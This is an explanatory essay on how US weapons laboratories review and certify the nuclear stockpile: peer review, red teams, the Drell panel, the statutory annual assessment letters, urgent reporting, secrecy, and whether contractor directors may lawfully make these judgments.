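The National Academies reported concern that many staff and managers were moving between the two design laboratories, and that NNSA was encouraging the laboratories to share codes and methods of analysis. Sharing can avoid duplicated work, but two laboratories that run the same code will agree even when the code is wrong.

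People less familiar with a weapon have caught errors that insiders missed. Sandia's in-house reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force made changes to mitigate the problem. In another case, someone with experience in nuclear fuel suggested a better way to study plutonium aging, and both design laboratories adopted it. Outsiders still need specialists to explain how the weapon works, so a team with both is probably best.

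### The 2015 study of peer review

The National Academies committee that collected these examples began meeting in June 2014. Paul Peercy, a retired University of Wisconsin dean, and Jill Dahlburg of the Naval Research Laboratory co-chaired it. The committee visited all three laboratories, asked each to count its reviews, and looked for cases where review had succeeded or failed.

Each laboratory took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them internal. The committee judged the system "healthy and robust" overall, with some weaknesses. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for any but the major reviews on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do about the findings. Sandia had just adopted guidance that called for broad outside participation, but its staff's presentations indicated that outsiders joined reviews of components and subsystems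 only occasionally.

The committee found no clear example of a review that had missed a problem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fault that reviewers missed in an explosive package could stay hidden as long as nobody tests one, and because the laboratories supplied many of the examples.

Few reviews led to a major change of course. The National Academies attributed this partly to the skill of the design teams and partly to the work people do before a review. Designers who recheck their calculations because experts will question them often find any mistakes themselves. A review can therefore be useful even if the reviewers find nothing.

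The committee recommended short written guidance for the two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and more outside experts on Sandia's reviews. It also wanted the design laboratories to keep separate design capabilities and methods so that each could keep checking the other. It expected the separate capabilities to cost more, but thought the benefits would probably outweigh the expense. For high-priority issues, it recommended that Sandia have independent teams produce competing designs.

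In 2015, the National Academies were more worried about design competition than about peer review. The laboratories had held no full competition to design an explosive package since nuclear testing stopped in 1992. The National Academies expected that no staff with hands-on experience of weapon design and nuclear testing would remain in "the next decade or so," which means roughly now. Peer review may suffer too, because people who have never designed a weapon may be less able to tell when a colleague's design is wrong. The National Academies therefore recommended a series of competitions in which the laboratories would build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. None of the prototypes would enter the stockpile.

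In an earlier competition, to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by NNSA and Defense Department staff. The criticism improved both designs, but because it came early in the process and in front of that audience, it left lasting resentment at the laboratories and mistrust of NNSA. For future competitions, the committee wanted NNSA to publish its requirements and selection criteria before work began, and to let the teams answer technical criticism before presenting their designs to outsiders.

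Dual validation avoids the public contest. Its results go to the director who asked for them, and no funding decision depends on them, so designers have less reason to be defensive. The drawback is that the government learns of a warning mainly through the director's summary.

### The Drell panel

Even a warning that reaches senior officials may have no effect. In 1990, the armed services committees of Congress requested an independent review of nuclear weapon safety. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the panel, with Foster and Charles Townes as the other members. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended.

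One of these problems involved the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. People had raised concerns about it several times since 1974. A fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash involving a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. Yet bombers kept ready for immediate takeoff carried the missile until 1990, when the danger became public.

Its warhead lacked a modern electrical safety system that Sandia had developed in 1972. The system isolates the parts that detonate the warhead behind two switches called strong links. Analysis and tests suggested that each switch would fail to block stray electricity in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If the two switches fail independently, the chance that both will fail is less than one in a million, which was the government's standard for such accidents. The first weapon with the system entered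 the stockpile in 1977, but by 1990 only 52% of weapons had it.

The SRAM-A case was mainly a failure to act on a known danger, since the laboratories had recommended keeping the missile off bombers on runway alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were safe, but that testimony from the three laboratory directors undercut that assurance.

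The panel blamed this partly on conflicts of interest. The military service that used a weapon always chaired the two joint groups concerned with its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. Safety improvements could also make a weapon less capable. For example, one type of explosive is much less likely to detonate in a fire but contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. The W88 warhead didn't use this explosive, even though the warheads sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. The panel called for a national review of whether to accept that risk.

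Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for Congress the same year, was more reassuring and called the weapons' nuclear safety record perfect. The panel agreed that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but 45 years without such an explosion cannot show that a warhead meets a one-in-a-million standard. By the mid-1990s, even the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, in part because the government had retired older weapons.

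The panel proposed red teams with more power than today's. The Energy and Defense Departments would run them jointly, and each design laboratory would chair the review of the other's designs. Nobody developing a weapon could help review it. The red team could take unresolved safety disputes to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the two Secretaries. The red teams that Congress required in 2002 cannot take disputes past the laboratory director in this way.

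The panel also wanted whoever claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof in a dispute. Section 6117 has no such rule, so a director may hear a red team's doubts, find them unproven and report full confidence.

### Reading the analysis or repeating it

A red team costs little because it reviews work that already exists. A second analysis costs more because it needs another group of designers with their own codes and full access to the data. The House Armed Services Committee report gives an example of what the extra money can buy. Until the late 1980s, designers could simulate an accidental detonation in only two dimensions. Three-dimensional simulations, which faster computers made possible, showed that the two-dimensional ones had sometimes been misleading and that some warheads were more dangerous than anyone had believed. Reviewers who only read the two-dimensional work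 would probably not have discovered this.

The laboratories once tried a much fuller version of the second analysis. In a project called dual revalidation, begun in 1996, two teams separately reassessed the whole W76 warhead, including its design, test history and inspection record. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque site, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California site. The teams were not fully separate, because both drew most of their component specialists from Albuquerque. The work helped identify parts that needed replacing, but it took years. The laboratories did not repeat it, and later turned to smaller reviews considered less cumbersome, including the present dual validation teams.

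Moving responsibility for a weapon to another laboratory can produce a second analysis as a by-product. When Livermore took on refurbishing the W80, a Los Alamos design, its staff had to review the whole design thoroughly before they could change it. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times.

Document reviews also take substantial staff time when there are hundreds a year, as the National Academies noted. The Academies advised the laboratories to be selective about reviews by general advisory boards.

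The best compromise is probably to have a red team read everything and to repeat only the important analyses that no test can settle. Many of Sandia's components don't need a repeat analysis, because the laboratory can test them. The explosive package does, because no test can settle the analyses of it and one wrong assumption could affect every weapon of a type. Congress should therefore make dual validation of the package mandatory. It should also let the red team add issues to the director's list, since a director might otherwise leave out the most awkward one.

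## Writing the letter and delivering it to the President and Congress

After hearing from the reviewers, the director writes the letter. GAO found that directors relied on the annual assessment reports, the red team's findings and advice from their own experts and managers. In the 2006 cycle, the Los Alamos and Livermore directors also began meeting to hear technical briefings from their staffs. NNSA prescribed the format of the assessment reports but let each director choose the format of the letter, provided it met the law's requirements.

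### What the letter must contain

Section 6117(e) of title 10 of the U.S. Code lists those requirements. The letter must give results for each weapon type the director is responsible for. In 2021, Los Alamos National Laboratory said it assessed four of the seven weapon systems in the stockpile, the B61, W76, W78 and W88. The law sets no scale or pass mark for the results. According to GAO, the commander of Strategic Command reports whether his confidence in each type's reliability has increased, decreased or stayed the same. The directors' letters would be easier to compare from year to year if the law required the directors to report this too.

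The director must also say whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve an issue that the assessments have identified. The statute's term for this answer is a "determination," which carries legal weight. A director who answers yes must name the specific test and explain why other options are unavailable or would not resolve the issue. Laboratory officials told GAO that the alternatives include replacing components, refurbishing weapons, retiring some of them and approving exceptions to the military requirements. If a part had corroded and simulations gave conflicting estimates of the effect, for example, a director who called for a test would have to explain why the plants could not replace the part.

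A director who answers that no nuclear test is needed does not have to explain why. That is reasonable for a country with a testing moratorium, but it means that the expected answer needs the least justification. The question covers only tests that would resolve an issue in the assessments, so the answer has no bearing on whether a test is needed to develop a new weapon or impress another country.

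The letter must also identify tests that are not necessary but might have value, and discuss what they would add. For example, a test might reduce the uncertainty about an aging part even though the weapon still has an ample margin. NNSA and the Nevada test site use this information when planning for a possible return to testing. Naming a useful test does not mean recommending it, though someone who favored testing could quote the letter as a recommendation.

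For each test a director names as necessary or useful, the director must judge whether the country is ready to carry it out if the President orders it. Laboratory staff track the condition of the Nevada site throughout the year and brief their colleagues for the assessment. If a director names no tests, the text appears not to require a judgment on readiness.

Next, the director must state whether the scientific tools behind the assessment are adequate. According to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, Congress extended this statement in 2021 to cover cyber assurance, roughly the confidence that nobody has tampered with the computers and software. Cyber assurance matters more for these weapons than for most machines because simulations have replaced full nuclear tests.

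A similar statement covers the production plants' tools for identifying and fixing problems. In 2006, laboratory officials told GAO that directors had to judge only whether the plants' capability was sufficient for them to assess the weapons, not the plants' overall capability. This reading seems too narrow, because a plant may be able to find a faulty part but not make a new one. Since 2021, directors have also had to state how confident they are in the plants' tools, which makes it harder to defend simply calling them "adequate".

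The letter must summarize and discuss the red team's findings. For a dual validation team, the law requires only a summary of the results, so a director can report that the rival laboratory disagrees without responding to the disagreement.

Since 2013, the letter has also had to summarize every significant finding investigation that began or was active during the previous year and for which the laboratory has full or partial responsibility. Sandia shares responsibility for each weapon with a design laboratory, so the same investigation can appear in two letters, and readers can compare the accounts.

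### When a director lacks money or data

Finally, the director must identify and discuss any matter that makes it harder to assess the weapons accurately. GAO's 2007 account mentions this item only for the commander, but the current text applies to all four officials.

This item lets a director report that a weapon is probably fine but that the evidence for this has become weaker. Without it, a director who was short of money or data would have to either express more confidence than the evidence supports or cast doubt on a weapon that probably works. For example, if a plant inspected only half of the planned weapons and found nothing wrong, the director would have no defect to report, but the President and Congress should know that the smaller sample was more likely to miss one.

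The item also lets the director raise a shortage with people outside NNSA. NNSA funds the laboratories, so it may have caused the shortage. A complaint in the letter also reaches Congress, which decides the budget.

"Any matter" is broad enough to include a broken machine, the loss of experienced designers or missing data. It seems to include political pressure too, although a separate provision already forbids officials to constrain the directors' advice. Another section of the U.S. Code requires mechanisms to ensure that each laboratory has "full and complete access to all weapons data" for the peer review behind the annual assessment. A director whose reviewers could not get a rival laboratory's test records could cite that section in the letter.

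Directors also have a reason to overuse the item, since a laboratory gains from almost any complaint about money. Congress should therefore look for a link between the shortage and a particular judgment. A statement that the laboratory needs a new X-ray machine is of little use by itself, but reviewers can check a statement that, without the machine, the laboratory cannot tell whether the cracks in a particular warhead are growing.

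### Assembling the package

GAO counted seven kinds of report in one cycle. Only three of them reach the President.

| Report | Who writes it | Who receives it | Goes to the President? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment report | Technical staff of the responsible laboratories | Directors and the Nuclear Weapons Council | No |
| Red team report | Red team | Laboratory director | No |
| Director's letter | Laboratory director | Secretary of Energy and the Council | Yes |
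| Stockpile Assessment Team report | Strategic Command's advisers | Commander | No |
| Commander's report | Commander of Strategic Command | Secretary of Defense and the Council | Yes |
| Project Officers Group report | Joint Defense and Energy group for each weapon type | The Council | No |
| *Report on Stockpile Assessments* | The Council, for the two Secretaries | President, then Congress | Yes |

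The Project Officers Groups take most of their technical material from the laboratories' assessment reports. They add information from the military services, such as how many weapons are deployed and what the services' own tests have found.

The package is the Council's *Report on Stockpile Assessments*, which contains the directors' letters, the commander's report, an executive summary and a joint letter from the two Secretaries. The joint letter gives an overall assessment and must state clearly whether any official has concluded that there is a technical requirement for a nuclear test. Readers would therefore see one director's call for a test at once, even if everyone else disagreed.

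Officers at about the rank of colonel review the summary and joint letter first, followed by a standing committee and then the full Council. Before signing, the Secretary of Energy gets an extensive briefing from senior NNSA officials and the three directors. According to Strategic Command officials, the Secretary of Defense had no formal briefing and relied on his staff to raise any problems. If that is still true, the directors brief only one of the two signatories.

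NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the executive summary was worth the effort, because it took more than five months and, one of them said, mostly restated technical information. Congressional staff and a former National Security Council official disagreed, because they used it to spot issues and compare conclusions from year to year. Their view should probably count for more, since they were the ones reading it. Staff also told GAO that getting both Secretaries' signatures took a long time anyway, so dropping the summary would not have saved much time.

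### The dates

For the current cycle, the law sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2026 | Directors and commander | Submit their reports to the relevant Secretary and the Council |
| February 1, 2027 | Secretaries of Energy and Defense | Send the package to the President |
| March 15, 2027 | President | Forward it to Congress |
| March 30, 2027 | Directors and commander | Brief the defense committees, if the President has not forwarded the package |

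GAO's 2007 account gives March 1 as the Secretaries' deadline. In 2013 Congress moved it to February 1 but didn't change the President's deadline, so the President now has six weeks with the package instead of two.

The 2005 cycle shows how the 14 months divide up. The laboratories did their technical analysis from December 2004 to July 2005. The directors and the commander finished their reports by mid-October, well before the December deadline. The Council worked on the executive summary from late September until the end of February, and the package went forward in March 2006, when the analysis was more than seven months old. Because a cycle lasts longer than a year, work on the next assessment normally starts before Congress has seen the previous one.

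### Comments without changes

The Secretaries must send each report to the President "without change." They may comment on it, state their own conclusions about the stockpile and add any other information they think appropriate. If a director writes that a warhead needs more flight tests, the Secretaries can say they disagree, but they cannot delete or soften the sentence. The President must forward what he received to Congress and may add his own comments.

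This protection starts only when the director submits the letter, so it does not stop an official from persuading a director to change a draft. NNSA staff also comment on the accuracy of the laboratories' draft technical reports, which helps catch errors but lets the agency see unwelcome findings early.

The rule also doesn't cover the executive summary, which the President is more likely to read than four technical reports. Government officials write the summary and could soften a director's warning. But the originals are in the same package, so congressional staff with the right clearances can check the summary against them.

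In the 2005 cycle, the summary highlighted the officials' disagreements over scientific tools and the long-term need for testing, although GAO did not disclose who held which view. Separate letters let a reader see where the experts differ. If the four officials had been required to agree on a single report, they would probably have found wording that everyone could accept, and the President might not have learned of either dispute.

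### If the President sends nothing

Until 2013, the law did not say what would happen if the President failed to forward the package. Congress then added the mandatory briefing. This helps a director whose company depends on a government contract, because a briefing required by law is not an act of defiance.

A briefing is a poor substitute for the package, however, because the law requires the officials to speak about their own reports but does not entitle the committees to copies of those reports or to the Secretaries' comments. Members would have to ask the right questions without having read the documents.

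The text is also unclear about what happens if the Secretaries send the President nothing by February 1. He has to forward only what he has received, so he could argue that he had missed no deadline. The committees would presumably reply that they had no package and were owed a briefing. Congress could settle this by requiring a briefing whenever the package has not arrived by March 15, whoever caused the delay.

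### Reporting urgent problems

The annual route is far too slow for reporting a serious new defect. A laboratory that discovered one in January 2027 would have missed that cycle's letter. The next letter would be due in December 2027 and might not reach Congress until March 2028, 14 months after the discovery.

If a nuclear test were urgently needed, officials would report that outside the annual process. But a Defense Department official told GAO that preparing a test could take 18 months or more, so an annual report would eventually reflect the decision.

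Section 6124 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*, makes urgent reporting a legal duty. It applies to any difficulty at a laboratory or production plant that has "a significant bearing on confidence in the safety or reliability" of a weapon. The reporting works as follows:

1. The head of the laboratory or plant reports the difficulty to the NNSA administrator "as soon as practicable" after discovering it.
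2. Within 10 days of receiving the report, the administrator sends it, with comments, to the President, the two Secretaries and the congressional defense committees.
3. The report also goes to the President and Congress with that year's annual package.

This duty is broader than the annual assessment in some ways. It applies to the heads of the production plants, who write no annual letter, and it covers problems unrelated to testing. The administrator also sends the report directly to Congress, without waiting for the President to forward it.

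But the 10 days begin only when the administrator has the report, and the director decides when there is enough to report. A cracked part in one weapon might be an isolated accident, but the same crack in three weapons from different production batches would be much harder to dismiss. When the evidence falls between those two cases, a director could reasonably wait for more inspections or use them as an excuse to delay bad news. A fixed deadline might produce many false alarms, so "as soon as practicable" is probably the better rule, but it relies heavily on the director's honesty.

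Another difference from the annual law is that section 6124 requires the administrator to transmit "the report" but does not add the words "without change." An edited report would arguably not be the report that the director submitted. It would still be sensible for Congress to add those words, since an agency might want to soften an urgent warning more than any other report.

According to the source credit in the U.S. Code, Congress first enacted this duty in September 1996, six years before it wrote the annual assessment into law. Older references cite the duty as 50 U.S.C. 2533. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved both this duty and the annual assessment to title 10 and kept existing orders and contracts in effect. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* corrects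 drafting errors in several of the relocated sections but does not change these two.

### What stays secret

The annual package must be "in classified form only," with the correct classification level marked on each portion. The law does not require a public version, even when every assessment is favorable.

Most of this secrecy is reasonable, because a letter might reveal which warhead has the smallest margin or which parts are wearing out, and an adversary could use that. But the secrecy also hides matters of ordinary public interest, such as whether a director asked for money to fill a gap in the data, how the director answered the red team, or whether a Secretary disputed a finding.

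They also cannot check the laboratories' public statements against the letters. In 2021, an annual assessment coordinator at Los Alamos said that the letter assures the President "and the world" that the stockpile remains safe, secure and effective. He may well have been right, but anyone without access to the letter has to rely on his statement.

GAO's 2007 study is the best public substitute. GAO staff reviewed the directors' and commander's reports for the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed the people who wrote and used them. The study described the process and revealed that officials had disagreed, without publishing the technical details. Congress could ask GAO to repeat the study every few years. It could also require a one-page public statement of whether any director had called for a test and whether any had reported an obstacle to an accurate assessment. The statement would not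 have to identify a weapon or its fault.

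## Deciding whether a contractor may hold this judgment

US law probably allows a contractor's employee to write the director's letter, because the letter only advises the government. The President decides whether to conduct a nuclear test, and the Secretaries of Energy and Defense draw their own conclusions about the stockpile. But no court or agency appears to have ruled on the letters, so this answer is an inference from general rules.

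| Rule | What it restricts | Why the letter probably passes | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental functions | Work that only federal employees may do | The letter is advice | Few officials can evaluate the advice |
| Appointments Clause | Who may appoint people with significant federal authority | The director cannot bind anyone | The director has a continuing legal duty to make a "determination" |
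| Limits on private delegation | Giving governmental power to private parties | Officials keep the decision | Officials cannot correct the letter |

### Formal authority and practical dependence

Both sides can cite the wording of section 6117 of the U.S. Code. Congress used one term, "covered officials," for both the laboratory heads, who are company employees, and the military commander of Strategic Command. Each must give a "determination" on testing, and the Secretaries may not alter the report, which is unusual protection for a contractor's work.

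The same section lets the Secretaries send the President their own conclusions about the weapons, which may contradict a director's. An unfavorable letter has no automatic consequence, so the government never needs a director's agreement to keep, retire or test a weapon.

The directors therefore have almost no formal authority, meaning the legal power to change what the government or anyone else must do. They have influence because the officials who do have that authority depend on them and cannot easily use it without them. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation but seldom knows enough to say that the surgeon's diagnosis is wrong. Most of the legal argument is about how much of this dependence the law allows.

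### Inherently governmental functions

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Read plainly, that definition could easily cover vouching for nuclear weapons.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget agency, gives more detailed rules in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). Under the letter, a function is inherently governmental if it involves sovereign powers, such as arresting someone or representing the United States in an intergovernmental body. It is also inherently governmental if it involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others are open, unless existing policy and official oversight already limit the choice.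 Giving officials information, advice or recommendations is normally not inherently governmental.

The director's letter fits that exclusion well. The guidance lets contractors choose their techniques, whom to consult, which conclusions to emphasize and how often to test. A director who trusts one simulation over another, and therefore reports low confidence in a warhead, has exercised a good deal of discretion, but the government has not yet committed itself to anything.

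The same guidance complicates the case by ruling out contractor work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively preempts the officials' decision. Agencies need enough trained people of their own to evaluate the work independently. Discussing contractors who draft pricing documents, the office warned against "rubber stamp" approval by a government "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge." An objector could say this describes the annual assessment. The Secretary of Energy has about two months with the letters, and almost nobody outside the laboratories could repeat a year's calculations in that time.

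The ban on altering the letters probably helps, even though the usual remedy for a contractor's influence is to have an official correct or approve the work. If a Secretary could edit the letter and sign it, the President would receive a contractor's draft under an official's name. With separate documents, he can tell which judgment came from the laboratory and which from the government, and he can see when the Secretaries have added nothing of their own.

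The letter probably belongs in the intermediate category that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy calls work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do this work, but agencies must give special consideration to using federal employees and must supervise any contractor more closely. Recommended safeguards include writing a range of acceptable decisions into the contract, assigning enough qualified officials to manage it, labeling contractors' work where people might mistake it for the government's, and avoiding conflicts of interest.

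Some of this supervision would damage the assessment. A contract that set a range of acceptable conclusions about a warhead would defeat the purpose of asking the director. The government can properly specify the questions, as section 6117 does, but not the answers, so it has to rely more on the other safeguards, especially having enough qualified officials.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid here than in most contracts. The three laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term work that agencies cannot do as well themselves or through ordinary contractors. The office gave such centers as an example of why it should not reserve all closely associated work for federal employees. But the government's purchasing rules require the centers to work objectively and independently, without organizational conflicts of interest. A laboratory that assesses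 its own designs probably could not meet a strict reading of that requirement.

The guidance also covers "critical functions," which an agency needs to control its mission and operations. Contractors may perform them if the agency keeps enough expertise to stay in control. Knowing whether the warheads work is a critical function for NNSA. The strongest objection under this policy would therefore be that NNSA has too few experts of its own, not who signs the letter.

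The office rejected two broader approaches that would have made it harder to justify having contractors write the annual assessment letters. About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking it to treat critical and closely associated functions as inherently governmental. A few other commenters proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved work for federal employees if outsourcing it created serious risks that officials could not adequately control. The office replied that this test would probably identify much the same functions as its own approach and might cause confusion. The annual assessment looks like a counterexample to the claim of overlap, because the office's approach treats it as advice even though the government has great difficulty checking it.

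Even if the letter failed these tests, section 6117 would probably prevail. Congress assigned the task by statute to the heads of the laboratories, knowing that contractors ran them, and an executive branch policy cannot override a statute. Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rulebook, covers the same subject as the policy. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, but a new version could not override the statute either.

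### The Appointments Clause

A constitutional objection would be more serious, because the existence of the statute would not be enough to defeat it. Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint less senior officers, but it may not let a private company do so. If a laboratory director were an officer, the company's choice of director would be invalid, at least for the annual assessment.

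The modern test for who counts as an officer comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that an appointee who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. The members of the Federal Election Commission had not gone through the required appointment process, so they could investigate and report but could not make rules or bring enforcement suits. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges were officers because they held continuing positions and issued decisions containing findings, legal conclusions and remedies.

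According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), the Justice Department's guidance for federal agencies, an officer must both hold a continuing position that is part of the federal government and exercise significant authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, updated in May 2026, also gives the test from *Lucia*.

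A directorship is almost certainly a continuing post, because the duty to assess the weapons recurs every year and passes from one director to the next. Congress could not avoid the clause by making such a post expire each December and renewing it each January.

It is less clear whether the post is part of the federal government. The label Congress uses, such as "officials" for the directors, does not settle this. The Supreme Court has asked whether the government created an organization and controls it. Congress had declared that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was not a government agency, but the Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it by special law and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The companies that run the weapons laboratories look private by comparison, since their parent organizations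 own and control them.

One could object that section 6117 gives the duty to the head of a laboratory, not to a company, and that the government founded the laboratories and owns their sites. The Office of Legal Counsel also acknowledged that its test comes from cases about government corporations and may not suit every arrangement.

The director's lack of authority is therefore a safer defense. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) defined sovereign authority as lawful power to bind the government or third parties for the public benefit. Most contractors lack this power, which is why they are not officers. Being a contractor does not itself exempt them. The opinion also excluded from officer status people who can only advise or inform, since their advice has no legal effect until an official acts on it.

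One of the opinion's historical examples resembles the annual assessment. In 1899, the House Judiciary Committee had to decide whether members of Congress had accepted a federal office by sitting on a commission whose job was to investigate and report. The committee concluded that the commissioners held no office, because they were "mere advisory agents" who could not decide any question or bind the government.

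The objector answers that the law calls for a determination from a director rather than a suggestion, and that a person can be an officer even if others may review their decisions. In the early republic, the revenue official who classified imported goods was an officer, even though an importer could appeal the classification as far as the Secretary of the Treasury. But that classification took effect unless somebody overturned it, whereas a director's determination has no effect on a weapon unless somebody acts on it.

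A small change in the law could remove this defense. If Congress barred any warhead from the stockpile unless a director signed for it, the director could force a weapon out of service by refusing to sign. This would resemble the power to grant or refuse a government license, which the 2007 opinion counted as sovereign authority. A company's employee could probably hold such a power only if a government official could overrule the refusal.

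Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have proposed a test that would help the objector. They would treat every federal civil official with "responsibility for an ongoing statutory duty" as an officer, however minor the duty. A director's duty is ongoing and statutory. The Office of Legal Counsel declined to adopt the test, partly because it could require formal appointments for much of the federal workforce. Even if the Supreme Court adopted it, the objector would still have to show that a director was a federal official.

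The two Justice Department opinions also differ in emphasis about contractors who do have governmental power. In 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel thought that such a contractor would hold an office if the power was continuing. In 2025, it stressed that the Appointments Clause does not apply to people outside the government. A separate constitutional limit on giving federal power to private parties would apply instead.

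### Delegating power to private parties

The classic case on that limit is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, to set hours and wages that bound everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down, objecting that it let private businesses regulate others whose interests might conflict with their own.

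Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which private parties were subordinate to a federal agency. They could propose prices, but the agency decided whether to adopt them.

The Court considered private advisers again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone carriers to fund a program that, among other things, lowers telephone bills for people with low incomes. A private nonprofit company owned by an association of carriers estimates the program's expenses and adds up the carriers' expected revenues. The FCC uses these figures to set the charge. In June 2025, the Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the FCC relied on the company "only for non-binding advice," in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

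The Harvard Law Review's comment on the decision, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, lists what persuaded the Court that the FCC was in control. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, makes the rules it must follow and reviews complaints against it afresh. The FCC can also revise the company's projections before approving them, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. The government has less control over a weapons laboratory's advice.

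| | The FCC's private administrator | A weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | Estimates of expenses and revenues | A judgment on each weapon type |
| Who chooses its leaders | The FCC appoints the board | The operating company chooses the director |
| Whether officials can change its work | Yes | No, but they can send contrary conclusions |
| Who makes the final decision | The FCC sets the charge | The President decides on testing |

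An objector could fairly argue from these differences that the FCC has far more control over its adviser than a Secretary of Energy does, if control means being able to find and correct an adviser's mistakes. An FCC accountant can check whether someone has added up revenues correctly, but a Secretary of Energy cannot check a simulation of an exploding warhead.

The objection is hard to sustain because the rule limits the transfer of governmental power, and the letter does not transfer any. The coal producers in 1936 could impose wages on their competitors, and the FCC's administrator supplies figures for a charge that carriers must pay. But a director's letter requires nothing of anyone outside the government, so the Secretaries can reasonably leave it unedited.

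Some of the justices' other comments also suggest a challenge would fail. Justice Jackson questioned whether the doctrine against private delegation was viable at all. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that limits on delegation were weaker in national security. But he was discussing power that Congress gives to the executive branch, so his point helps the laboratories only indirectly.

A court may never have to decide the matter, because a plaintiff would need to show that a letter had caused a concrete injury, and the letters are secret and bind nobody. The Office of Legal Counsel also declined in 2007 to judge particular positions beyond a few examples. Presidents and Congress have long accepted the letters, which makes the arrangement look more secure because the Office gives history and practice significant weight in disputes about appointments.

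### Whether officials can really disagree

The legal defense assumes that officials can reject a director's advice, and sometimes they can do so without repeating the analysis. If a director reports high confidence in a warhead and the Secretary of Energy has doubts, the Secretary can order more inspections or ask the rival laboratory to examine the warhead. Those precautions make sense even if the director is right.

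Rejecting a call for a nuclear test would be much harder. The director would already have explained in the letter why no other option would work. The Secretary would have to persuade the President, and eventually Congress, that the person who knew most about the weapon was wrong. In practice, the Secretary therefore depends most on the director's advice when it would have the largest consequences.

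The rival design laboratory can check a director's conclusions, but a contractor runs that laboratory too. Comparing the two contractors' advice gives the government some real control, but is no substitute for having its own experts.

Having a federal official, such as the NNSA administrator, sign the assessments would not solve this problem, because the calculations would still come from the laboratories. The government could hold the administrator responsible more easily, but the administrator might know less about the weapon than the people who drafted the text. It would also be harder to tell who had made the judgment.

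A better remedy would be for NNSA to assign a few federal scientists to each weapon type and give them the same data the director has. Without repeating the whole analysis, they could tell the Secretary which conclusions they had checked, which they doubted and which they had to accept on trust. If they accepted nearly everything on trust, the Secretary would at least know that the government had no independent opinion.

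### The Bell Report and public accountability

Federal officials have worried about this kind of dependence since at least 1962, when David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, led a review of government contracting for research and development. The officials who signed the resulting report included Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then owned the weapons laboratories.

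The Bell Report defended the use of contractors, who had given the government access to scientists and institutions it could not easily replace. But it said officials must decide what research the government needed and judge the results. Agencies needed capable scientists of their own to do that, and the report warned that low federal pay made them hard to recruit and keep. It recommended better pay and more attractive work in government laboratories. The 2011 procurement guidance likewise tells agencies to keep enough expertise to supervise their contractors.

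For the annual assessments, the case for contractors also depends on their position outside the chain of command. A civil servant has to submit an unwelcome assessment to a superior who may have a policy to defend. A director appointed by the President could be in an even worse position, for example if the President had promised to resume nuclear testing and the director had to tell him that no test was necessary. A contractor has its own interests, including its fee and the renewal of its contract, but they do not change with every election.

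The drawback of letting a contractor hold this judgment is a loss of public accountability. The Senate does not confirm the directors, and Congress cannot impeach them as it can a civil officer. The Office of Legal Counsel described the Appointments Clause as a way to make a small number of publicly known people responsible for the quality of appointments. That responsibility is less clear when a company chooses the director of a laboratory that the government owns and funds. If a director gave the President bad advice for years, the company, NNSA and the Secretary of Energy could blame one another. The letters are also classified, so the public might never learn about the bad advice.

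Separating factual judgments from value judgments makes these arguments easier to weigh. A laboratory is the best place to answer factual questions, such as whether a cracked part will prevent a warhead from working, but officials should decide how much risk of failure the country accepts, because that is a political question. The FAIR Act's definition reserves value judgments in government decisions for federal employees.

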